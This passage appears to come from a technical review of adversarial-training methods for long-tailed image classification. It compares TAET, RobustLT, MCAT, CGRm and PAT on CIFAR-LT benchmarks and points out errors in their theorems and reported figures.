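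On DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images in seven categories with a natural imbalance ratio of 59, TAET's balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 21.74%, compared with 21.04% for AT-BSL. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 14.3%. For CIFAR-100-LT, the paper reports only ordinary accuracy, a measure it criticises, and TAET led by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

*Taming the Long Tail* later retrained the methods on three random versions of CIFAR-10-LT, using a 28-layer wide network, and its results were less favourable to TAET. At a ratio of 50, TAET reached 27.88% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.15% for plain adversarial training and 28.92% for RoBal. It did better at a ratio of 10, with 37.55% on the eight rarest classes under PGD, compared with 30.26% for RoBal. At a ratio of 100, its clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.2 points,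 while no other method exceeded 0.7. Negative class weights could cause such instability. The small number of rare images could also cause it if the class losses are averaged over a batch, since at that ratio a batch of 128 often contains no truck images.

TAET's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. Wang and colleagues calculate that it needs 39.2% less than adversarial training for all 100 epochs, but their formula scales down the computation for the 40 clean epochs twice. They estimate that an epoch with attacks takes about 7.2 times as much computation as one without, so TAET needs (40 + 60 × 7.2)/(100 × 7.2), or 66%, of the computation for full adversarial training, which is 34% less. TAET uses less memory only during the first 40 epochs. The second stage needs as much memory as ordinary adversarial training, so TAET can't run on a smaller graphics card.

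### Rarity or high loss

The two methods are based on different explanations of why the tail is weak. Cho and colleagues attribute it to the number of examples and leave differences in difficulty between classes to future work. Their teacher is trained on as many cats as trucks, although cats are harder to classify. TAET ignores the number of examples after its averaging term and treats a high training loss as a sign of a weak class, so it can respond to cats as well as trucks.

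Training loss is an unreliable guide to how much weight a class needs. A class that looks like its neighbours keeps a high loss however much weight it gets, and the extra weight harms performance on those neighbours. Trucks are a rare class with only 100 training images. Once a network has memorised them, their loss is low, and TAET reduces their weight or even makes it negative. But robustness on new trucks collapses during this same phase, as it did for AT-BSL. The balanced teacher avoids this problem because its targets stay fixed while the student trains, and on the smaller network accuracy on trucks held steady to the end.

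## Larger training perturbations for rarer classes (2026)

Self-distillation and TAET, like the methods before them, train every class with the same perturbation budget, normally 8/255. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Lilin Zhang, Yimo Guo and colleagues make the budget depend on class size. Their method, RobustLT, uses larger perturbations for rare classes such as trucks than for common ones such as aeroplanes, and increases all the budgets gradually from zero during training. It leaves the loss and the network unchanged, so it can be combined with any of the earlier methods. REAT had also tried to make the attack depend on class, but its class weights, unlike a larger budget, don't change a PGD perturbation.

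The idea of unequal budgets predates RobustLT. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves that unequal budgets can narrow the gap between a common and a rare class in a two-class model. *DAFA* (2024), a method for balanced data, is based on a similar theorem, in which the class with the larger training budget ends up with a lower clean error. RobustLT adds a formula for setting the budgets from the class sizes.

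### A bound on robust risk

Each update in adversarial training uses attacks made against the network as it was before the update, and the worst attacks against the updated network may be different. Lilin Zhang and colleagues derived a bound on the final network's robust risk, meaning its expected loss under attack. If all T iterations count equally, the bound is

final robust risk ≤ (1/T) Σ_t L_t + (1/T) Σ_t t·D_t

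L_t is the loss of the network from iteration t on adversarial examples made against the previous iteration's network. D_t measures how far the adversarial examples shift when the network changes. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of images has to move to turn into another.

They identify two faults in ordinary adversarial training, one for each sum. The first is a skewed objective. Training lowers L_t on imbalanced data, while the test set is balanced. With C classes, the difference between the balanced and imbalanced risks is

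Σ_i (1/C − P_i)(R_i − R_1)

where P_i is the share of class i in the training data, R_i is its robust risk and class 1 is the most common. In the earlier example with robust errors of 20% on aeroplanes and 90% on trucks, it is about 34 percentage points. The difference disappears if every class is equally robust.

The second fault is that the adversarial examples shift between iterations. Lilin Zhang and colleagues argue that the shifts are largest early in training, when the network changes fastest, and that a good method should limit them at that stage.

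The bound gives this second argument little support. D_t is multiplied by t, so early shifts add least to the bound. The full theorem also allows any non-negative weights on the iterations, as long as the weights sum to T. With all the weight on the last iteration, the bound reduces to L_T + D_T, which is valid however much the examples shifted earlier.

### How unequal budgets move the boundary

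Lilin Zhang and colleagues used a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes to show that budgets can correct the skewed objective. As in the example from Hu and colleagues, some inputs are strong and others are weak enough for an attack to reverse. They found that training budgets between the typical sizes of the weak and strong inputs make the classifier rely more on the strong ones, and that the right pair of unequal budgets puts the boundary midway between the classes.

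The second result is easiest to see in the single-input example from the discussion of SRAT, with the common class centred at −m, the rare class at +m and K times as many common examples. Training budgets of ε_c and ε_r move the centres to −(m − ε_c) and m − ε_r. The best boundary is where the two bell curves, scaled by class size, have the same height. For that point to be the middle,

K · e^(−(m − ε_c)²/2) = e^(−(m − ε_r)²/2)

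and taking logarithms gives

(m − ε_c)² − (m − ε_r)² = 2 log K

The rare class has fewer examples, so the attack has to bring them closer to the boundary to give them equal influence there.

Suppose m = 3 and K = 50, and the common class trains with no perturbation while the rare class trains with a budget of 1.92. The boundary is then in the middle, and an attack of size 2 causes 16% error on each class, the same as when the rare class had a weight of 50.

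### Where the square root of log K comes from

For any a ≥ b ≥ 0, (a − b)² is at most a² − b². Applied to the last equation, this gives

ε_r − ε_c ≤ √(2 log K)

Lilin Zhang and colleagues concluded that the difference in budgets should be proportional to √log K. However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, which the difference reaches when the attack moves the centre of the rare class all the way to the boundary. With m = 3 and no perturbation for the common class, the numbers are:

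| Imbalance ratio | Difference that balances the classes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 2.80 |

As the imbalance ratio K rises from 2 to 10, the required difference grows by a factor of 3.8, log K by 3.3 and √log K by 1.8. A formula based on log K would therefore fit the model better at moderate imbalance. Lilin Zhang and colleagues say in their appendix that the square root depends on their simplified setting. The main lesson they draw, which the model does support, is that rarer classes need larger budgets.

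It also shows that balancing the classes this way is sometimes impractical, because the common class's budget in the example has to be below 0.2, a tenth of the test attack's budget. There is not always a pair of budgets that balances the classes while keeping the classifier focused on strong inputs, although Lilin Zhang and colleagues state that there is. Hu and colleagues' example has four strong inputs centred at ±1 and weak ones at ±0.5. A classifier that uses only the strong inputs can meet both aims only if the imbalance ratio is below about 1.65. At a ratio of 50, it would need at least 32 strong inputs.

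### The budgets for CIFAR-10-LT

RobustLT gives class y the training budget

ε_y = (1 − α)·ε + α·ε·√(log K_y) / S, with S = Σ_j P_j √(log K_j)

where ε is the usual 8/255 and K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y. Dividing by S keeps the average budget over all training images at ε. The setting α controls how unequal the budgets are, and α = 0 gives every class the usual budget.

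For CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, S is about 0.65. The budgets, in units of 1/255, are:

| Class | Training images | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 5,000 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Car | 3,237 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Bird | 2,096 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Cat | 1,357 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Deer | 879 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Dog | 569 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Frog | 368 | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| Horse | 239 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
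| Ship | 154 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Truck | 100 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

The test attack has a perturbation limit of 8/255 for every class. With α = 0.5, the training limit is twice that for trucks and half that for aeroplanes. The step size scales with the limit, so PGD can reach the larger limits in the same number of steps.

Because of the square root, a third of the whole range lies between aeroplanes and cars, although there are only about 1.5 times as many aeroplanes. The average of 8/255 is somewhat misleading because aeroplanes make up 36% of the images. Averaged over the ten classes, the budget is 11.8/255 with α = 0.5 and 10.3/255 with α = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments on this dataset. RobustLT's attack is therefore stronger on most classes as well as more unequal.

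### Increasing the budgets gradually

To limit the early shifts in the adversarial examples, RobustLT multiplies every budget at epoch t by

min( (t − 1)/(βT), 1 )

where T is now the number of epochs. On CIFAR-10-LT, β was 0.8 for every base method except TAET, for which it was 1. In a run of 100 epochs with β = 0.8 and α = 0.3, the first epoch uses clean images, trucks have a budget of 6.4/255 at epoch 41, and all classes have their full budgets from epoch 81. This resembles TAET's clean first stage, but without the sudden switch.

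A gradual start is common on balanced data, where it usually takes up no more than 20% of training and has little effect, according to Lilin Zhang and colleagues. They found that a much longer increase helped on long-tailed data, although too large a β raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

As evidence of greater stability, they plotted adversarial examples from epochs about ten apart and found that the two sets overlapped more with the gradual increase. Small perturbations account for some of this overlap, because they keep both sets close to the same clean images. The gradual increase may also help by reducing robust overfitting, because the network has less time to memorise its training images under the full attack and the task keeps getting harder for most of the run.

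### Results with six base methods

Lilin Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six methods, using a 28-layer wide network and three random versions of each dataset. They define the tail as the 80% of classes with the fewest images, which on CIFAR-10-LT means everything except aeroplanes and cars. Their AT-BSL includes AutoAugment, which partly explains its higher baseline. Each cell gives accuracy without and with RobustLT:

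| Base method | AutoAttack, all classes, ratio 50 | PGD, tail, ratio 10 | PGD, tail, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 26.15 / 27.49 | 24.45 / 28.14 | 10.87 / 13.73 |
| AWP | 27.50 / 27.59 | 26.08 / 27.73 | 11.74 / 13.02 |
| RoBal | 28.92 / 31.03 | 30.26 / 36.80 | 18.45 / 26.89 |
| REAT | 27.11 / 29.98 | 27.57 / 32.17 | 14.31 / 21.17 |
| AT-BSL | 34.57 / 37.49 | 39.86 / 44.43 | 26.39 / 32.28 |
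| TAET | 27.88 / 29.64 | 37.55 / 39.84 | 20.28 / 24.45 |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, though AWP's gain under AutoAttack is well within the variation between runs. The tail gains are large compared with most in this field, and they mostly persist under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. At a ratio of 50, AT-BSL's tail accuracy rose from 28.60% to 35.98% under PGD. *Taming the Long Tail* also reports a rise from 24.84% to 30.70% under AutoAttack.

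Some of the improvement on the tail classes came from lower accuracy on the common ones. AT-BSL's PGD accuracy over all ten classes rose from 37.98% to 42.11%. Together with the tail figures, these averages imply that accuracy on aeroplanes and cars fell from about 75.5% to 66.6%. This trade-off is expected when the boundaries move towards the common classes, and it was worthwhile on a balanced test set. Clean accuracy usually rose too, but at a ratio of 100 it fell by 1.5 points for AT-BSL and 0.7 for RoBal.

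### Comparison with UDR, CFA and DAFA

Lilin Zhang and colleagues compared RobustLT with three other methods that can be added to existing adversarial training:

- UDR treats an attack as a shift in the whole distribution of images. The usual attack on each image is a special case of such a shift, as *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains.
- CFA sets each class's budget from its current robust accuracy, which it measures on a validation set according to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025).
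- DAFA gives each class its own loss weight and budget, and shifts robustness between similar classes.

The table gives PGD accuracy on the tail, at a ratio of 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for CIFAR-100-LT:

| Dataset and base method | No addition | UDR | CFA | DAFA | RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, RoBal | 22.19 | 18.28 | 23.52 | 23.22 | 29.19 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, AT-BSL | 28.60 | 29.78 | 30.27 | 30.30 | 35.98 |
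| CIFAR-100-LT, plain | 13.28 | 15.02 | 15.41 | 15.23 | 16.32 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, RoBal | 15.32 | 18.28 | 17.95 | 17.91 | 19.51 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, REAT | 14.47 | 16.65 | 17.28 | 16.66 | 18.08 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, AT-BSL | 18.79 | 22.46 | 21.40 | 22.12 | 23.34 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, TAET | 13.15 | 16.43 | 16.69 | 16.46 | 18.01 |

RobustLT led the next-best addition by 5.7 points in both CIFAR-10-LT tests, but by only about one point on CIFAR-100-LT. On a 20-class version of Tiny-ImageNet-LT with plain adversarial training, it led DAFA by 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues later reran the same comparison.

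The CIFAR-100-LT baselines look too low at an imbalance ratio of 10. Without RobustLT, AT-BSL's tail accuracy was 25.34% at a ratio of 5, 18.79% at 10 and 16.45% at 50, so most of the drop came between 5 and 10. With RobustLT, accuracy fell much more smoothly, from 26.07% to 23.34% to 17.54%. RobustLT therefore appears to add 4.6 points at a ratio of 10, but only 0.7 at 5 and 1.1 at 50. The other base methods show the same pattern. The real gain on this dataset is probably closer to one or two points.

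CFA, by contrast, gives larger budgets to more robust classes, which in long-tailed data tend to be the common ones. In the version that Zhao and colleagues give, the budget is (λ + r_c)·ε, where r_c is the class's robust accuracy and λ is a constant. Yet CFA raised AT-BSL's tail accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT about as much as DAFA did. The budgets may not be the reason, since *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) notes that CFA also changes how training averages the network's weights.

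### The weaker effect on ResNet-18

The gain for AT-BSL on CIFAR-10-LT depended heavily on the network. PGD accuracy on the tail at a ratio of 50 was:

| Network | AT-BSL | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.50 | 32.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.01 | 34.07 |
| DeiT-S (a vision transformer) | 27.95 | 28.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.60 | 35.98 |

Lilin Zhang and colleagues concluded that RobustLT suits large models better, but size alone does not explain the pattern, since ResNet-50 is considerably larger than ResNet-18 and gained about the same. WideResNet-28-10 also started almost three points below ResNet-18. A large network should not do worse on rare classes unless something went wrong in training. Overfitting is the obvious candidate, since it hurt AT-BSL more on a wide network in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Some of RobustLT's large gain may therefore come from recovering robustness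 that the wide network had lost to overfitting.

### What excessive budgets do

Robust accuracy rose with α up to a point and then fell. Lilin Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to budgets outside the range in which the classifier learns to rely on strong inputs. If the budget for trucks is too large, the attack can reverse even the strong inputs, leaving no useful evidence in the perturbed trucks. In the example with a single input, a budget above 3 moves the average truck to the wrong side of the midpoint.

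Budgets for common classes can also become too small. At α = 0.6, the highest value tested, trucks train at 17.8/255 and aeroplanes at only 3.2/255, well below the test attack of 8/255. The network can then use features of aeroplanes that this attack easily reverses. The drop in accuracy at high α could come from budgets that are too large for rare classes or too small for common ones.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) similarly warns that the larger budgets in an earlier method for balanced data could lower average clean and robust accuracy. It instead keeps the budget fixed and strengthens training with AWP.

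### Does the linear theory explain the gains?

In the two-class model, unequal budgets and balanced softmax both remove the effect of log K on the boundary. If balanced softmax has already removed it, the right-hand side of the balancing equation is zero and the best budgets are equal. Unequal budgets would then move the boundary past the middle and lower average robustness.

In the experiments, RobustLT helped most when added to methods that already correct the logits for class size. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it raised tail accuracy by 5.9 to 8.4 points for three such methods, RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL. It added only 2.9 points to plain adversarial training and 1.3 to AWP, which lack this correction and should have needed the unequal budgets most. Unequal budgets were also less effective than the correction. Plain adversarial training with RobustLT reached 13.73% on the tail, while RoBal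 without it reached 18.45%.

One explanation is that balanced softmax corrects too little once a deep network has memorised the rare images, so the decision boundary may still favour the common classes. Larger perturbations also make those images harder to memorise, which would help the rare classes even if the class-size bias were gone. The plots by Lilin Zhang and colleagues fit this second effect, since the perturbed rare images were more varied when rarer classes had larger perturbation budgets. However, a larger budget would make them more varied whether or not it reduced memorisation.

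Training AT-BSL with the same gradual increase and a budget of about 10/255 for every class would help distinguish between the explanations. If tail accuracy rose nearly as much as with RobustLT, the gain would come mainly from stronger attacks on the rare classes, and giving the common classes smaller budgets would matter little.

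## Feature geometry and the direction of errors (2026)

RobustLT controls how far an attack may move an image, but not which class the attacked image comes to resemble. Two other 2026 methods address this. MCAT (Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training) tries to keep the features of attacked images close to those of their own class, and spreads the weight vectors of the classes evenly. CGRm (Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing) attacks the network at intervals to see which classes it mistakes for which, then widens the margins between those pairs.

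### A generator for the features of each class

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, give two reasons why rare classes are less robust. First, the common classes dominate training and squeeze the weight vectors of the rare classes together. Second, rare classes have so few images that an attack can easily push their features into regions where no real images lie, and the network then learns to be robust in those regions instead of around real images.

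To tell when this happens, MCAT needs a description of where the features of each class normally lie, which Xian and colleagues call the class's manifold. They train a small network for each class, the generator G_y, which turns a list of 128 random numbers z into a vector of 512 features. The generator minimises

E ‖G_y(z) − φ(x)‖²

where φ(x) stands for the features of a clean image x from class y. After this they freeze the generators. The distance of any feature vector u from class y is then

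d_y(u) = min_z ‖u − G_y(z)‖²

and a few gradient steps on z approximate the minimum.

Xian and colleagues argue that this is feasible even for rare classes, because features have a simpler structure than pixels. It is still difficult, because each generator has about 1.7 million weights and the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT has five images at an imbalance ratio of 100.

The generator's loss has a more basic problem. It compares the output for a random z with a randomly chosen image, so z carries no information about which image to reproduce. If μ_y is the average feature vector of the class, the loss splits into

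E ‖G_y(z) − μ_y‖² + E ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖²

The generator affects only the first part of the loss, which is smallest when it outputs μ_y for every z. A fully trained generator would therefore reduce the manifold to a single point, and d_y would be the squared distance from the class average, so searching over z would change nothing. Yet in a test on CIFAR-100-LT, five search steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.4% to 37.5% and increased training time by 18%. Either the generators stop well short of the minimum or the code uses a different loss.

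### The penalty inside the attack

During training, MCAT's attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ · d_y(φ(x + δ))

with λ = 0.1. Unlike REAT's class weights, this can change the direction of a PGD step, because the penalty has its own gradient. A perturbation that makes a truck look like an aeroplane scores well on the loss but pays for every bit of distance from the usual truck features.

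The penalty makes the attack weaker, in that an unrestricted attack can always reach at least as high a loss. An attacker at test time faces no penalty for leaving the manifold. Xian and colleagues found that features drifted furthest in the tail classes, so the penalty should restrain attacks on those classes most. RobustLT does nearly the opposite, giving trucks a larger budget than aeroplanes.

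The sign in front of λ also differs between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the weight update minimises the same expression that the attack maximises, which trains the network to move attacked features away from their class. The appendix's plus sign would correctly train the network to move them closer, but it would also make the attack favour distant features, so neither sign works for both the attack and the training. Wu and colleagues had already written the two losses as separate formulas, and MCAT seems to need the same separation.

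The sign also matters for one of the paper's two theorems, which states that robust risk is at most the MCAT objective plus a remainder that shrinks like 1/λ. With the plus sign, the bound holds trivially, without a remainder, because the penalty is never negative. With the minus sign, the direct argument leaves a remainder of λ times the distance that the worst-case features have drifted, which grows with λ. The proof avoids this by treating features far from the manifold as rare. Such features are rare among natural images, but an attacker can push the features of every image that far.

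### Evenly spread class vectors

The other part of MCAT acts on the last layer. If W is the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors, W Wᵀ contains the dot product of every pair. Xian and colleagues penalise its distance from a matrix with one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else:

R = ‖W Wᵀ − aI − b·11ᵀ‖²

(They print the product in the reverse order, which would compare features instead of classes and is presumably a slip.) The target is a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which all vectors have the same length and every pair is separated by the same, largest possible angle. The cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, so the angle is 120° for three classes, about 96.4° for ten and about 90.6° for a hundred. It does not depend on class size, so trucks end up as far from aeroplanes as cars do.

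Their first theorem is meant to connect this angle with robustness. It assumes that feature vectors and weight vectors have length 1, and that a perturbation of size ε moves the features by at most Lε. If θ is the smallest angle between two class vectors and

ε < sin(θ/2) / L

then no permitted perturbation can change the prediction for any image.

This cannot be right. If every possible image kept its label under changes of size ε, one could turn a picture of a truck into a picture of an aeroplane in steps smaller than ε without changing the label. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label would therefore satisfy the theorem.

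The mistake is in the first step of the proof, where Xian and colleagues take the margin between the correct logit and the next highest to be at least sin(θ/2). For ten evenly spread classes, that is 0.745. But suppose the features of a truck image lie between the two class vectors, 48.0° from "truck" and 48.4° from "aeroplane". The assumptions allow such an image, and the network classifies it correctly with a margin of cos 48.0° − cos 48.4°, or about 0.005. Spreading the class vectors raises the largest margin an image can have, but the margin is still zero at the boundary however the vectors are arranged.

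The last step of the proof has a separate error. An attack can lower the truck logit and raise the aeroplane logit by Lε each, so the margin can shrink by 2Lε. The proof includes this factor of two but drops it from the final condition. Even if the minimum margin existed, the budget ε would have to be below sin(θ/2)/(2L).

A corollary in the same paper correctly states that an image with margin γ keeps its label under any perturbation smaller than γ/(2L). But this guarantee depends on the image's own margin and on how sensitive the features are to the pixels, and the regulariser limits neither. SRAT and REAT had the same problem. Xian and colleagues plot tail robustness rising as the smallest angle grows, so it is reasonable to encourage a larger angle, but this result doesn't fix the theorem.

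### MCAT's ablation and results

The ablation used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, with three runs per row. The starting point has the same figures as TRADES elsewhere in the paper. The last three columns are under AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean | Robust accuracy | Balanced robustness | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 56.10 | 25.90 | 17.30 | 12.10 |
| With the manifold penalty | 56.30 | 27.60 | 19.40 | 15.80 |
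| With evenly spread class vectors | 56.50 | 28.60 | 21.80 | 14.90 |
| Full MCAT | 62.30 | 34.60 | 27.40 | 20.00 |

Balanced robustness is 7 to 9 points lower than ordinary robust accuracy, so the test set must be imbalanced, as it was for TAET. This makes balanced robustness the better figure to compare.

The penalty helped the tail slightly more and the spread vectors helped the average over classes more, which fits their purposes. Separately, the two parts raised clean accuracy by 0.2 and 0.4 points and balanced robustness by 2.1 and 4.5 points. The full method raised clean accuracy by 6.2 points and balanced robustness by 10.1. The parts may reinforce each other, but such a large gain in clean accuracy would be surprising from two changes that barely affect it alone. Xian and colleagues list the modified PGD attack as a third ingredient of the full method, so the last row may include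 a change that the rows above it lack.

On this dataset, MCAT beat the next-best method, self-distillation, by 4.3 points in balanced robustness and 3.9 on the tail. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT the leads were 4.4 and 3.4 points. These would be large gains, but the paper's results are inconsistent. For the same dataset and imbalance ratio, it reports MCAT's overall accuracy under AutoAttack as 34.60% in the main comparison, 31.50% in a comparison across imbalance ratios and up to 37.6% in the test of search steps. That spread is wider than MCAT's lead over the other methods. The baseline results are also well above those in earlier papers.

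Class-uniform sampling, in which every class appears equally often in training, may also have favoured MCAT. The paper lists it as part of the protocol that the methods share. MCAT has no other correction for class size, so it would benefit from this sampling. AT-BSL already corrects for class size, so it would correct twice and lean towards the rare classes.

### How CGRm measures weak classes

CGRm starts from an observation that Li and colleagues had also made, that attacked images from rare classes are mostly misclassified as common ones. Zhao and colleagues add that these errors follow particular routes from rare to common classes. For the view that common classes influence the decision boundaries too much during the attack, they cite several works, including *Rethinking Frequency Modeling* by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), which is on tail-aware dynamic adversarial training.

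Every ten epochs, CGRm attacks a monitoring subset of the training images and records how often the network predicts each class for each true class. With TRADES as the base method, the loss for an image of class y is

L = L_BSL(x, y) + w_y β_y · KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ) + λ_m · w_y Σ_(j≠y) G_yj · max(0, m − z_y + z_j)

where x′ is the attacked image and the logits z are those of x′. The first term is balanced softmax on the clean image. The second asks for consistent predictions, with a class weight w_y and a coefficient β_y. The third asks the correct logit to beat certain wrong ones by a margin m, and the graph G determines which. The attack itself uses the larger budgets for rare classes from *Taming the Long Tail*.

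The weights and coefficients come from the robust accuracy a_c of each class on the monitoring subset. Each class gets a score

s_c = (g_c + e_c) / average of (g_j + e_j) over all classes

where g_c is the amount by which a_c falls short of the average class, or zero if it doesn't, and e_c is the error rate 1 − a_c. Suppose the average robust accuracy is 40%, the average shortfall is 10 points, trucks are at 20% and aeroplanes at 75%. The denominator is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Trucks score (0.2 + 0.8)/0.7, or 1.43, and aeroplanes score 0.25/0.7, or 0.36. A moving average then smooths the scores, because robust accuracy on a few rare images is noisy.

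Zhao and colleagues describe the weight w_c and the coefficient β_c as two independent factors, one for how much a class counts and the other for how consistent its predictions must be. Their formulas are

w_c = (1 + s_c) / average of (1 + s_j)

β_c = β · (1 + s_c/s̄) / average of (1 + s_j/s̄)

with upper limits to prevent extreme values. But the scores average 1 by construction, so s̄ = 1, and both factors come to (1 + s_c)/2 unless a limit applies. The consistency term multiplies them, which means that CGRm uses one factor squared. In the example it is 1.21² = 1.47 for trucks and 0.68² = 0.46 for aeroplanes.

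The squared factor never drops below a quarter, so CGRm avoids the negative weights that could arise in TAET. But it shares another weakness with TAET. The monitoring images come from the training set, so if the network also trains on them, the truck weight will fall once the network has memorised the 100 truck images.

### The graph of confusions

For each pair of different classes, the graph entry before smoothing is

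G_ij = P_ij · h_j · A_ij

P_ij is the share of attacked images from class i that the network classifies as class j. The factor h_j = √(n_j/n_max) gives more weight to common classes as targets. A_ij is 1 divided by the distance between the average attacked features of the two classes, after scaling both averages to length 1.

Suppose the monitoring subset contains 50 trucks. Under attack, the network still recognises 10 of them and classifies 25 as cars, 10 as aeroplanes and 5 as ships. With the class sizes of CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50 and some invented distances, the truck entries are:

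| Predicted class | P | h | Distance | Entry | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Aeroplane | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ship | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

For the car, the calculation is 0.50 × 0.80 × (1/0.5) = 0.80. Zhao and colleagues keep the three largest entries for each class and rescale the remaining ones to an average of 1. The last column shows this rescaling only for trucks. A moving average then blends the result into the existing graph, which starts at zero.

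Suppose an attacked truck image has logits of 3 for truck, 2.5 for car and 1 for aeroplane, and the margin is m = 1. The truck logit leads the car logit by 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the margin, so the car adds 2.24 × 0.5 = 1.12 to the sum. The aeroplane adds nothing because the truck logit leads its logit by 2, which is more than the margin.

RoBal sets its margins from class sizes and a few tuned constants, although Zhao and colleagues write that they come from confusion patterns during training. An image of a truck therefore needs a slightly larger margin against "aeroplane" than against "car", because aeroplanes are more common, even though cars look much more like trucks. In the example above, CGRm instead gives "car" more than three times the weight of "aeroplane".

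### What each part of CGRm contributes

Zhao and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using TRADES and a ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD, and the tail is the eight rarest classes. The last column follows from the other two robust figures, because aeroplanes and cars make up the rest of a balanced test set:

| Version | Clean | Clean, tail | Robust | Robust, tail | Robust, aeroplanes and cars |
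|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CGRm | 68.29 | 62.39 | 34.92 | 27.06 | 66.4 |
| Without balanced softmax | 56.10 | 45.56 | 32.38 | 20.49 | 79.9 |
| Without the class weight | 68.27 | 62.01 | 34.78 | 25.04 | 73.7 |
| Without the class-dependent coefficient | 67.78 | 61.51 | 34.47 | 24.96 | 72.5 |
| Without the graph margin | 67.92 | 61.67 | 35.41 | 24.61 | 78.6 |
| Balanced softmax only | 64.60 | 58.79 | 32.96 | 22.31 | 75.6 |

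Balanced softmax is again the most important component. Removing it lowers robust accuracy on the tail by 6.6 points and overall clean accuracy by 12 points. Li and colleagues could not get TRADES to converge with balanced softmax, but CGRm trains with that combination. Gradually increasing the perturbation budgets may help, because both loss terms then start with almost no perturbation.

Removing the class weight gives 25.04% on the tail, and removing the class-dependent coefficient gives 24.96%. Similar results are expected if the weight and the coefficient are the same number, because removing either one leaves the consistency term with one copy of that factor instead of two.

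The graph margin raises tail robustness by 2.5 points and lowers average robustness, with all ten classes weighted equally, by 0.5. Zhao and colleagues call this a small average loss for a substantial gain on the tail, but robustness on aeroplanes and cars falls by about 12 points. Clean accuracy on those two classes falls by only about one point. The margin evidently moves boundaries towards the common classes, as logit adjustment does, and leaves more of their images within reach of an attack.

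It is still unclear whether the direction of errors matters, because the ablation removes the margin altogether. The same total margin might work as well if it were spread evenly over every wrong class or assigned by class size alone. Wu and colleagues' experiments give some reason to suspect this, since a uniform margin with a correction at test time was as robust as the full set of pairwise margins. Zhao and colleagues also kept the unequal budgets, so the ablation does not show how much of the 27.06% depends on them.

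### CGRm against methods that correct for class size

Like RobustLT, CGRm can be added to other training methods. With a 28-layer wide network on CIFAR-10-LT, tail accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Base method | No addition | With RobustLT | With CGRm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 15.48 | 17.75 | 25.09 |
| TRADES | 17.29 | 18.44 | 22.65 |
| AWP | 14.78 | 24.70 | 30.55 |

The comparison with RobustLT flatters CGRm, which brings balanced softmax with it. None of the three base methods has a correction for class size, and RobustLT doesn't add one. The fairer rivals are RoBal, which reached 24.53% in the same test, and AT-BSL, which reached 22.59%. CGRm on top of plain adversarial training was half a point better than RoBal, and on top of TRADES it was about level with AT-BSL. On CIFAR-100-LT, RoBal's 17.66% was above the 17.03% for plain adversarial training with CGRm. (These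 comparisons are rough, since several of the rerun older methods scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which should not happen with the same network.)

Only the combination with AWP is clearly ahead. It reached 30.55% on the tail of CIFAR-10-LT, 21.83% on CIFAR-100-LT and 14.90% on Tiny-ImageNet-LT, compared with 24.53%, 17.66% and 11.96% for the better of RoBal and AT-BSL. AWP's main failing on long-tailed data was that it ignored class size, which balanced softmax corrects. Zhao and colleagues didn't report results for a network trained with only AWP and balanced softmax, which would show how much of the gain comes from the weights and the graph.

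### Soft labels with weight perturbation

*Posterior Mismatch Matters* (ICML 2026) also uses weight perturbation but attributes the problem to the labels. It argues that labels with complete certainty discard the real uncertainty about an image's class, bias the estimate of class frequencies, and widen the gap between robustness in training and at test. Its method, Posterior-driven Adversarial Training (PAT), trains a surrogate model to estimate each image's class probabilities and uses those estimates as soft labels during adversarial training. PAT perturbs the weights to make the result less sensitive to errors in the estimates.

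The claim about overfitting is plausible, since self-distillation also used soft labels and overfitted very little on ResNet-18. The argument about class frequencies is less obvious. If the class probabilities are correct, each class's average probability over the training images should match its share of the labels, apart from chance. Counting labels therefore gives a noisier but unbiased estimate of class frequency on clean data.

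The abstract reports consistent gains on long-tailed benchmarks, with the largest gain on the worst-performing class. If soft labels explain these gains, the result is hard to reconcile with CGRm's approach. For a truck that resembles a car, PAT's label keeps some probability on "car", while CGRm's graph pushes the "truck" and "car" logits apart more strongly than those of any other pair.

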